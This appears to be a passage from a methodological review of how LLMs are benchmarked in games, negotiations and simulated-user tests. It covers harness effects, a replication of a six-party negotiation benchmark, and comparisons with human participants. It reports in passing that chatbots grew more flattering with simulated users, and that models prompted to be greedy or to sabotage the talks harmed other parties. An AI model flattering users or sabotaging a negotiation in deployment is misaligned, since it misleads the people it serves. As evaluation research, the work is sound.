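*LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* accounted for the opening player's advantage by comparing the language models' results with how simple programs usually did in the same seat. This helps, but it doesn't replace rotating the seats.

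### Reasoning, time limits and retries

Asking a model to reason can change its strategy as well as its skill. When Liu and colleagues repeated their games without asking for written reasoning, cooperation generally fell less as the history grew. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of rounds without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. This case isn't typical, because they selected the game with the largest difference for each model.

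Switching reasoning on or off is a much cruder change than limiting the number of reasoning tokens. To test a token limit, a tester would have to repeat the same games with several limits and record how often each model reached each limit. A model that reaches the limit before stating its move may seem to play badly or to format its replies badly, depending on how the harness handles unfinished replies.

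A time limit can make results depend partly on the hardware. In Lucca's tests on a local computer, models took about 1.3 seconds per decision when one model stayed in the graphics processor's memory, and 5 to 15 seconds when two models had to alternate in it. With a five-second limit, models would have lost moves because of this delay. Lucca's actual limit was 60 seconds, and the two models for which he reports timeouts exceeded it only six times in about 33,000 decisions, so it hardly affected their results.

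The rule for invalid replies mattered far more in the same study. Two small models had to write their moves in a fixed format without a list to choose from, and an illegal or unreadable move ended the turn. About 98% of their decisions were invalid, and they lost every game against the random program. When the harness restricted the same models to a numbered list of legal moves, they made no invalid moves. Llama 3.1 8B with the list beat Llama 3.1 8B without it in 41 of 50 games.

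Even with the list of legal moves, the models played poorly. Llama 3.1 8B won only 10% of its games against the random program and lost every game against a program with a few fixed rules. So the free-text score mostly measured whether the models could produce a legal move, while the score with the list came closer to measuring strategy. A report that gives only one of these scores should state which one.

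When a model runs out of retries, the harness has to make a move for it. Ye and colleagues allowed one retry in the prisoner's dilemma and then counted the reply as a defection, which makes a model that has trouble with the format look selfish. A tester can check for this by leaving out the games with forced moves and seeing whether the result changes.

### The same model in different harnesses

The harness includes the prompts, history, limits and retries, so changing it can change many things at once. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from agents working alone to write code or use tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

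Part of such a gap may come from how well the tester connected the harness to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. It also recommends running the same model in the same harness twice to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

In small tests, the variation between identical runs can be large relative to the effect of a protocol change. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used 15 customer service tasks with a simulated user. Changing one setting in the harness lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. But rerunning a Claude Sonnet model with no changes raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

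Whether the harness changes the ranking depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how well rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with results from 0.15 on a set of web tasks to 0.85 on another benchmark. The low figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found ranking reversals, while *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in all three harness settings it tested. But few reversals are possible among three models, and they are less likely if the models' scores are far apart.

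The best evidence on games between models comes from *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each participant is a model paired with a harness, and participants play ten strategy board games in groups of three. Three of the models played both in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and in a harness from the model's own maker. A participant's score is the percentage of opponents it finished ahead of, with ties counting half.

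| Model | OpenCode | Maker's own harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.6 | 75.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 58.3 | 70.2 | +11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 60.4 | +6.2 |

The three models rank in the same order in both conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Qwen3.8 Max shrinks from 17 points to 5. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's difference is about plus or minus nine points. If the intervals for the other two models are similarly wide, Qwen's gain is probably real, but DeepSeek's may not be.

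The averages also hide large differences between games. Qwen3.8 Max scored 42 points higher with its own harness in *The Castles of Burgundy* and 33 points lower in *Ark Nova*. Each combination played only 12 matches per game, so these figures are rough.

### One harness for all or the best for each

When every model runs in the same harness, the tester measures how well each one works in that particular setting. This is the right comparison for a developer who already has a system and wants to know which model to put in it. It also prevents a company from winning by writing better software around its model.

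Using the same harness for every model can still favour some models over others. The shared harness in *Beyond Final Scores* was Claude Code, which was built for one of the three models. Kimi's average over three attempts was about 0.05 higher in either of the other harnesses, though its best attempt changed little. A shared harness can also favour the model used to develop the prompts, which for clembench was GPT-3.5.

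A very basic harness can also make models hard to compare. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), models played some video games so badly without help that their scores were hard to tell apart. Adding a memory and a text description of the screen raised the scores and made them more stable. Those models are old, but the problem can recur with any game that is too hard for the models being tested.

Using the best harness for each model measures the complete product, which is the measurement someone choosing between finished agents needs. But it favours companies that have invested in a harness, and models that other developers have spent time tuning. A new or less popular model may do worse only because nobody has built a good harness for it yet.

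The harness built by a model's maker isn't always the best one for that model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations and found that the best harness for a model changed with the task, as did the advantage of using the maker's harness. Testers therefore have to search for the best harness, and should search equally hard for every model. Picking the highest of seven scores also means that the result partly reflects luck. *Harness-Bench* (2026) avoided this by choosing harnesses on some tasks and measuring the gain on others. In all 20 random splits of the tasks, choosing a harness for each model still beat using a single harness for all of them.

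If the budget allows, the most informative design runs every model in several harnesses, including at least one that none of the models' makers built. With a smaller budget, running all the models in the same harness is the better default for a claim about models, provided the tester checks that no model loses mainly because of invalid replies. A claim about the best available agent requires running each model in its best harness, and the ranking should then list both the model and the harness.

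### The settings a report must state

A few words are often enough to make a rule clear. For example, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) states that each request had a 90-second limit and two retries, after which the model forfeited that day of trading. Prompts are best published exactly as the software sent them. Retyping them can introduce errors, and readers may be unable to tell whether an instruction missing from the published list was also missing from the experiment.

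| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Opponents | what each prompt says about the other participants, and whether it is true |
| Prompts | the full text and layout, and how the results changed with other versions |
| Actions | their names and order, and whether the software shuffled them |
| History | how many rounds or messages each participant sees, and in what form |
| Turn order | who goes first, and how the positions rotate |
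| Reasoning | whether the prompt asks for it, the model's reasoning setting and the token limit |
| Time | the limit per reply, and what happens when it runs out |
| Invalid replies | the number of retries, the error message, the fallback move and each model's rate of invalid replies |
| Harness | the name and version for each participant, and which models the tester used to develop it |
| Model | the exact version and sampling settings |
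| Repeats | the number of runs, and how much the score changes when the tester changes nothing |

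## A replication of a negotiation benchmark

Students at the University of Amsterdam have twice replicated a test of negotiation among six parties, which Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. The later and larger replication is *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026).

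### Six parties and 720 deals

Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted the base game from an exercise for teaching negotiation. A company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the culture ministry, the city's governor, a workers' union, neighbouring cities and an environmental group, the Green Alliance. The six parties have to settle five issues with three to five options each, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 720 possible deals.

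Each party has a private score sheet that gives points for every option, with its favourite deal adding up to 100, and a minimum score below which it can't accept a deal. A deal succeeds if at least five parties can accept it, including Eventix and the ministry, which each have a veto. In the base game, 55 deals meet this condition, and all six parties can accept 12 of them.

The table works out four parties' scores for a deal that GPT-4 proposed as Eventix.

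| Issue | Option | Eventix | Ministry | Cities | Green Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | £1.5 billion | 29 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Location | mostly on land | 8 | 11 | 4 | 22 |
| Environment | improve it | 0 | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Compensation to cities | £100 million | 15 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Jobs, union to others | 2:1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 57 | 76 | 35 | 77 |
| **Minimum** | | 55 | 65 | 31 | 50 |

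The governor gets 48 points from the grant and the jobs alone and needs 30, so this deal succeeds whatever the union thinks of it. GPT-4 had first considered building offshore and paying the cities £200 million, which was worth 58 points to Eventix. It changed the location to please the ministry, then cut the compensation to get back above 55. The first version already gave the ministry 68 points, so the concession was unnecessary, but GPT-4 couldn't see the ministry's score sheet.

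Copies of one model usually play all six parties. Eventix opens by proposing a deal, and the parties then take 24 turns, with a new random order after every six. At each turn a model reads the last six public messages and writes private notes, a short public answer and, if it will speak again, a plan for its next turn. At the end Eventix makes a final proposal, and the software checks each party's points against its minimum instead of holding a vote.

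GPT-4 reached a successful deal in 81% of runs and a deal that suited all six parties in 33%. Abdelnabi and colleagues report 20 runs per setting, but each success would then add five percentage points, so 81% isn't possible. Both figures would fit 21 runs, with 17 successful deals, 7 of which suited all six parties.

### Results that depend on the game

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran the base game with 14 models, all now old. Two models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 succeeded in 95% and 90% of runs, so this game probably can't tell today's best models apart.

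They then tried three models on all five games in the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of runs with a successful final deal, with GPT-4's original results for comparison.

| Game | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Base, reworded | 86 | 55 | 60 | 95 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
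| Game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 |

Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-72B would have looked equal if tested only on the base game. On game 3, Qwen succeeded in 16 of 20 runs and Mistral-Small in none, although Mistral-Small, playing the lead party, proposed an acceptable deal at some point in half of its runs.

Some of the other changes in rank may be noise. With 20 runs, the margin of error is about 22 points either way for rates near 50%, so Mistral-Small's ten-point lead on game 2 could be due to chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support objective comparisons between models. That seems right for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o mini, whose order depends on the game, but Qwen was first or close to first on all five games.

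The choice of prompt can also bias the comparison. The prompt can include instructions for up to four steps before the model answers: calculating its score for earlier deals, inferring the other players' preferences, listing three candidate deals, and planning its next turn. In the original study, GPT-4 succeeded in 15% of runs with all four steps and in 81% with just the inference and the planning. Abdelnabi and colleagues then tested other companies' models with the combination that worked best for GPT-4.

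Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the four steps on two models. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B did best with none of the steps, succeeding 65% and 95% of the time, though Qwen did equally well with one other combination. With all four steps, which had badly hurt GPT-4's performance, the two models still succeeded 60% and 90% of the time.

These results are weak evidence about which prompt is best for either model. GPT-4o mini fell to 5% with one combination, but its other 15 results vary about as much as expected by chance, and Qwen's vary even less. Qwen beat GPT-4o mini with every combination, so that ranking doesn't depend on which steps the prompt includes.

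The benchmark also comes with a prompt that makes it easy to generate new games, but the games vary little. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran the prompt ten times with GPT-4, all the scenarios were construction projects, like the five existing games. Removing words such as "project" and "resources" from it produced other settings, including a military budget and the planning of a conference.

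### Agreement without negotiation

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also tested a simple player that uses no language model. Each party takes the last proposal and switches one issue at a time, in random order, to its own favourite option until it reaches its minimum. Eventix goes last. On the base game, this player reached six-party agreement 47% of the time, more often than 12 of the 14 models and than GPT-4 did in the original study. Its overall success rate was 63%, higher than that of eight of the 14.

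The comparison may not be exact, because Abdelnabi and colleagues calculated the rates for a similar player over the distinct deals it ended with, not over games. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues kept the rest of that procedure, so the 47% may also be a share of distinct deals. The original player, which started with each party's most important issue, had a six-party rate of only 28%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues couldn't reproduce that figure because the code was missing and the original paper didn't define importance clearly enough.

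A player that only adds up points and never argues can often find a deal that suits everyone, so a high success rate is poor evidence that a model can persuade others.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) found something similar in the earlier replication, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. They had GPT-4o mini play the lead party alone, with its own score sheet and the public description of the game but no messages from the other parties. It proposed a successful deal in nine of ten runs, compared with eight of ten when six copies of the model negotiated. The description reveals a lot about what the other parties want, including that the environmental group fears for local wildlife and that the other cities want compensation.

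With a different prompt, GPT-4o mini succeeded in three of ten runs alone and seven of ten in the group. Conversation may help in some setups, though ten runs are too few to be sure. García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mainly measures how well the lead party can guess a compromise and follow the format.

### Faults in the code

Abdelnabi and colleagues had published their code, which let both teams find mistakes in it. The most serious one involved the private notes that a model writes alongside its public answer. The model has to put the answer between two tags so that the software can separate the two. If the tags were missing, the software sent the whole reply to the other parties, including any secret scores. GPT-4, which judged whether a model had leaked secrets, could then count a formatting mistake as a breach of confidence.

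Carrasco Pollo and colleagues changed the software to tolerate small formatting mistakes and to end the run if it still couldn't find a public answer. They excluded these failed runs from the success rate, but the last column below counts them as unsuccessful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Leaks before the fix | Success before | Success after | Failed runs after | Success after, counting failed runs |
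|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 9 | 30 | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Ministral 8B | 7 | 25 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 41 | 10 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45 | 65 | 44 | 10 | 40 |

Before the fix, Qwen2.5 7B seemed far better than the other small models. Afterwards, its lead over two of them was only five to nine points, depending on how one counts failed runs. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues explain that agreement is harder once the parties can't read each other's notes. But two of the six models improved, and with so few runs, any one of these changes could be due to chance. The fault didn't affect models that followed the format, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, so it mainly distorted comparisons between weak and strong models.

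After the fix, leaks fell below 0.5% for every model, partly because the new check only looks for traces of the private notes, such as their tags. It would miss a model that stated its score in an ordinary sentence.

Another fault was that when the software couldn't read a deal in the final proposal, it used the lead party's last readable deal instead. This can only raise a model's success rate, and it helps models that often get the format wrong. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues don't report how much the correction changed each score. For Mistral-Small on game 3, the old rule could have given a success rate of at most 50% instead of 0%, because the lead party proposed an acceptable deal in only half the runs.

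The evaluation script also lowered the minimum for the lead party, Eventix, by 10 points. The prompt promises Eventix a 10-point bonus if all the parties agree, but the script applied the reduction whether they agreed or not. In one published game with a greedy party, GPT-4 played Eventix and made a final proposal worth 49 points to Eventix. The deal should fail because Eventix's correct minimum is 55, but it succeeds with a minimum of 45 because the ministry, the governor, the cities and the Green Alliance can all accept it.

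The lower minimum favours models that miscalculate or give away too much. In the replication, 24% of Mixtral's proposals were below the proposing party's own minimum. The lower of the two DeepSeek models' rates was 0.2%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the correct minimum, so if the original results included the reduction, the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

The two replications disagree about how many deals are acceptable in the base game. García and colleagues report an error in the original count and give 77 instead of 55, while Carrasco Pollo and colleagues again found 55. A computer can quickly check all 720 deals, so the teams must have used different rules or score sheets.

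### The same model with half the score

Two models appear in both the original study and the replication. On the base game, Llama 2 13B fell from 57% to 30%, and Mixtral fell from 65% to 30%.

One possible reason is that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues compressed larger models to fit them on their processors. They stored each parameter in four or eight bits, which can make a model less accurate. Chance and the corrected scoring could also have contributed, and the study can't separate these causes. The researchers also didn't rerun GPT-4, so every comparison with it uses results from two versions of the software.

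Budget was the main constraint. One negotiation took about four minutes with GPT-4o mini and more than an hour with either DeepSeek model, and the experiments took 422 hours in total.

### Greedy and hostile parties

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did replicate, with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, the finding that instructions to be greedy or hostile change how well individual parties do. When the environmental group was prompted to be greedy, it got more for itself. When it was prompted to sabotage the talks and target the union, the union got less than when the saboteur chose its own target.

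The effect on the whole group was less consistent. The table gives the percentage of runs with a successful deal.

| Instructions | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Lead party is greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Environmental group is greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Two allies of the lead party are greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| Everyone is greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
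| Saboteur chooses a target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur has a named target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

GPT-4's success rate fell in every variant, but GPT-4o mini's rose in four of the six. The rise from 55% to 95% with two greedy parties is unlikely to be due to chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a greedy party may push the others to make concessions sooner. They regard the original claim as confirmed, including the harm to the group, but their results support the claim of harm only when the lead party or every party is greedy.

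### Why long conversations cost more and vary more

Repeating a negotiation is expensive partly because a model usually has to read the conversation again at every turn. Davidson and colleagues give a formula for this. If messages average K tokens and there are T turns, the average amount of earlier conversation a model reads per turn is

K(T − 1)/2

The models read no messages at the first turn and T − 1 at the last, so they read an average of (T − 1)/2 per turn and a total of T(T − 1)/2 over the whole conversation. With messages of 200 tokens, ten turns require 9,000 tokens of reading and 50 turns require 245,000. Five times as many turns therefore need about 27 times as much reading, not counting the rules, which the software sends again at each turn.

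The negotiation benchmark limits how much conversation a model reads by showing it only the last six messages. At 200 tokens per message, that is at most 1,200 tokens per turn. The model can no longer see earlier offers, which is one reason it carries a private plan from turn to turn.

Results also become less predictable, because each reply becomes part of what the next model reads. A small difference early on can lead to a different negotiation. Setting the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero doesn't prevent this, because the software that runs the model still introduces small numerical differences.

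In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

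Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same task. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications. The agents in these studies all worked alone. In a negotiation, the other participants' replies vary too, though these studies don't measure how much variation each extra turn adds.

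More turns also give a model more chances to break the format. If a model writes an unreadable reply 2% of the time and one such reply ends the run, it fails about 40% of negotiations with 25 replies. Llama 2 13B had the same failure rate after the fix.

### What another team needs

To repeat a run, another team needs the same instances and random choices. The original negotiation code randomized the speaking order without a fixed seed, so nobody could reproduce its exact games. García and colleagues added seeds from 1 to 10. The models' replies will still vary, so a team repeating the benchmark also needs enough runs to compare averages.

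A replication also needs the exact prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues' release didn't include the prompts for the different combinations of reasoning steps, so both teams had to reconstruct them. Without any of the steps, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 30% of García and colleagues' ten runs and 65% of Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' 20. The difference may be due to chance or to different prompt wording.

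Full transcripts, such as those clembench publishes, let others correct scoring mistakes without paying for new runs. A tester could fix the lowered minimum or the substituted final deal by rescoring the old transcripts. Fixing the exposed notes requires new runs, because the other parties had already read the notes and may have acted on them.

The report should state any compression and give a dated version of each model, because a provider may change a commercial model, as Schlangen and colleagues note. Testing more than one model also helps show whether a finding is specific to one of them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) runs the same negotiation protocol on two models and cites a replication of this benchmark as its reason for doing so.

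Finally, a benchmark needs a simple baseline with published code. García and colleagues recommend designing the game so that a player who never communicates can't compete with players who negotiate. Developers can check this with a few cheap runs before they pay for a full tournament.

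## Comparisons with human partners and with deployed agents

A repeatable test can still show little about how a model deals with people. Researchers check for this by replacing one of the models with a person and keeping everything else the same. Most of these comparisons concern simulated users, which are models instructed to act as human users.

### Real and simulated customers

In τ-bench (tau-bench), a simulated customer asks a customer service agent to change an order or a flight booking. The agent must follow the company's rules and use software tools. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the correct result.

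Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time. They also tried 31 models as the customer. The agent did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The top figure is the highest of many results, so it probably includes some luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points.

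The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might give only a first name. They were also less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The table compares people and GPT-4o in the customer's role. Its counts are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
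|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate users or human conversation. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models had trouble following the task instructions. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

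Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't work well either. The researchers used their findings to write such a prompt for GPT-5 mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. On the same scale, different groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other.

People also disagreed with the automatic score. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Either can be wrong, because the program accepts only one final state of the database, and a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid.

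Inflated success rates don't change the ranking of agents if every agent benefits equally. Someone comparing models most needs to know whether simulated customers favour some agents over others, but the main experiment can't show this because it had only one agent.

### Which customers the simulation resembles

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent for τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two teams that used different simulated customers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between their agents.

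The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks with the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to those it always solved. The agent's success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%.

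These averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulated customer. On tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

The gap on the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated, because the same five runs were used to choose the tasks and to measure the simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Some such tasks would end up in the "never solved" group and then look easier with people, even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a person. This doesn't explain the gap at the middle level, though that gap comes from only three tasks.

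A simulated customer with one way of speaking can also hide differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. Among younger adults, the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

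Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, but only 24.5% of the failures with people. In 62.2% of the failures with people, the person was the cause, for example by misunderstanding the instructions or following only part of them. A developer who tests only with simulated customers will see too few of these misunderstandings, some of which a better agent might have cleared up.

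### Rankings by simulated users

A simulated user can rank models correctly even if it imitates a person poorly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. Some versions had extra training on users' preferences, and one received a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of each person, using a profile of that person.

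Overall, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the people did. But individual simulated users picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The people were not fully consistent themselves, since their ratings and rankings had the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

Both results can be true because the overall ranking combines 1,855 comparisons. A slight tendency to prefer the better version adds up over that many comparisons, while most of the individual errors cancel out. The researchers also shuffled the order in which the versions appeared. With a fixed order, the ranking would mostly have shown which version came first, because GPT-4o ranked the version listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%.

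A model graded messages from people and simulated users on a scale of 1 to 10. People averaged 1.2 for flattering the chatbot or agreeing with it too readily, while simulated users averaged 3.4. People averaged 7.3 for natural, informal writing, and simulated users averaged 2.3. When the instructions called for a controversial topic, people might raise abortion or immigration, while simulated users tended to choose safer debates such as universal basic income.

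The chatbots responded to these differences by being more opinionated and somewhat more flattering with simulated users. With people, flattery also built up over the conversation, as each side tended to flatter more in its next message after the other had done so. With simulated users, the chatbot tended to flatter less after the user had flattered more. A tester who uses simulated users to study flattery, as Petri's auditors may, could therefore miss how it grows in long conversations with people.

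Two rankings can also correlate highly even when their top models differ. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well models handle other people's emotions. Its rankings had a Spearman correlation with human preferences of 0.82 when Qwen3 Max played the user and 0.70 when DeepSeek V4 Pro did. But in the human ranking, two models from the middle of the simulated rankings came first and second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 were several places lower than in the simulated ones. A sample of the dialogues suggests that people liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which Gemini often used. Each simulator also gave its own model a higher score.

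### Profiles of real users

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) make the best case for simulated users in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which one of nine models, all now old, helped one of 107 people with maths or with writing a document. GPT-4o then played these users, first given only the task and some background, and later given a detailed profile of the person.

The profile could include what the person already knew, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. In the maths conversations, using the profile cut the average length of a simulated message from about 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people. The correlation with people's ratings of the models rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. These correlations are for averages over groups of conversations, and averages are easier to predict than a single rating.

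However, the profile came from the same conversation whose rating the simulation was supposed to reproduce. If a tutor explains badly and the student keeps asking for clarification, the profile will describe a student who often asks for clarification, which is a clue about the tutor. A fairer check would take the profile from the person's conversation with a different model.

Training may help user simulators rate conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators matched the human ratings in the same data better than prompted ones did. But these simulators only rated conversations that people had already had, whereas the specially trained models in τ-bench did badly at holding realistic conversations of their own.

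The main advantage of simulated users is their low cost. A maths conversation in *SimulatorArena* cost $5.33 with a person and about nine cents with a simulated user that had a profile. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### One model that writes both sides

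Some simulations of social life use a single model to write the whole conversation. Unlike any participant in a real conversation, that model has access to every character's secrets.

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral to compare three ways of simulating scenes between two characters with private goals, such as haggling over a chair or finding out whether they have a friend in common. In the first, a single model wrote the whole scene. In the second, two models each played one character and saw only that character's information. In the third, two models again played one character each, but also saw the other character's private information.

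When one model wrote both sides of the haggling, the characters reached a deal in 94% of scenes, compared with 30% when two separate players haggled. In the search for a common friend, the single model had a character mention the right name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, while separate players took until 39%. Human judges also found the single model's scenes more natural, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

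The version with shared secrets did about as well as the single writer in the search for a friend, so knowing the secrets was probably what mattered there. It did clearly worse in the haggling, where part of the single writer's success seems to have come from controlling both characters and making them agree.

These models are old, and newer ones may reach deals more often when they play separately. But a single model writing both sides will always have information that real participants lack. The referee in clembench and similar systems prevents this by sending each participant only what its role may know. A report on a simulated conversation should state whether separate models wrote the two sides and what each could see.

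### People's scores in the games

People can also play the games, which provides a reference point for the models' scores. Schlangen and colleagues report a user study in which people played 10 to 15 rounds of each of four clembench games.

| Game | Average quality score for people |
|---|---|
| Wordle | 72 |
| Taboo | 80.5 |
| Drawing a described grid | 95.2 |
| Picking out a described item | 100 |
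| **Average** | **86.9** |

OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model on the 2025 leaderboard, averaged 82.2 on the same games. The true gap between people and the model was perhaps larger, because people finished every game, while the quality score leaves out any game a model failed to finish.

Models have since improved. GPT-5.4 had a clemscore of 91.8 in the 2026 English games, so its average quality was at least 91.8. That is above the human average, although the two averages cover different sets of games. People may still be better at Wordle, on which every model in the 2026 edition scored poorly.

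A model that beats the human average at Taboo in self-play may still give clues that would puzzle a person, because the guesser is a copy of the model and may guess the word anyway. Pairing the model with a human guesser would test this directly, and the current clembench software lets a person play as a model's partner.

### Games, exams and tests of single abilities

If a game measures something useful, its scores should be related to other measures of ability. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared clembench games with two large sets of exam questions: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and BBH, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. It tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

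Momentè and colleagues conclude that games distinguish models better than exams do. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had similar exam scores but performed very differently in several games.

A wider spread of scores isn't necessarily a better measurement, though. A game with a strict reply format can separate two models just because one of them often breaks the format. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing models that were reasonably good at following instructions, but the models still had to follow each game's particular format.

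They also compared the scores with tests of 11 separate abilities, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people's beliefs. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both game and exam scores. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with game scores. Surprisingly, planning was more closely related to exam scores than to game scores.

Eight models form only 28 pairs. If there are no ties, at least 23 of those pairs must be in the same order on two tests for the Kendall correlation to be significant, so a single pair can change whether an ability counts as related to games. The 11 abilities also give 22 correlations with games and exams, of which about one would look significant by chance even if none were real. Larger models also tend to do better on nearly everything, so two tests can correlate even if they measure different abilities.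 The researchers call the link between games and social skills speculative, and that seems right.

### Five accounts on X

A tester can also give models a real task in public. The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other* describes Social Arena, which the start-up Arcada Labs launched on 15 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and GLM 4.7 each run an account on the social network X, all with the same instructions. Every hour, each model checks current trends and its own statistics, then decides whether to post, reply, like or share.

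In the early standings, Claude led in views with about 86,000, followed by GPT with about 83,000, and the others were far behind. Grok led in followers, but had only 76. Neither metric measures quality well.

These figures are also weak evidence about the models. Each model has a single account, and one popular post could account for the 3,000 views between first and second place. Nobody can rerun the same weeks on X to check. X's software determines who sees a post, and the accounts cover different subjects: Grok tends to post about Elon Musk and space travel, Claude about sports, Gemini about technical AI topics and GPT about animal behaviour. A model that happened to settle on a popular subject would get more views without writing any better. Because each model adjusts to its own statistics, early luck could also shape its later posts.

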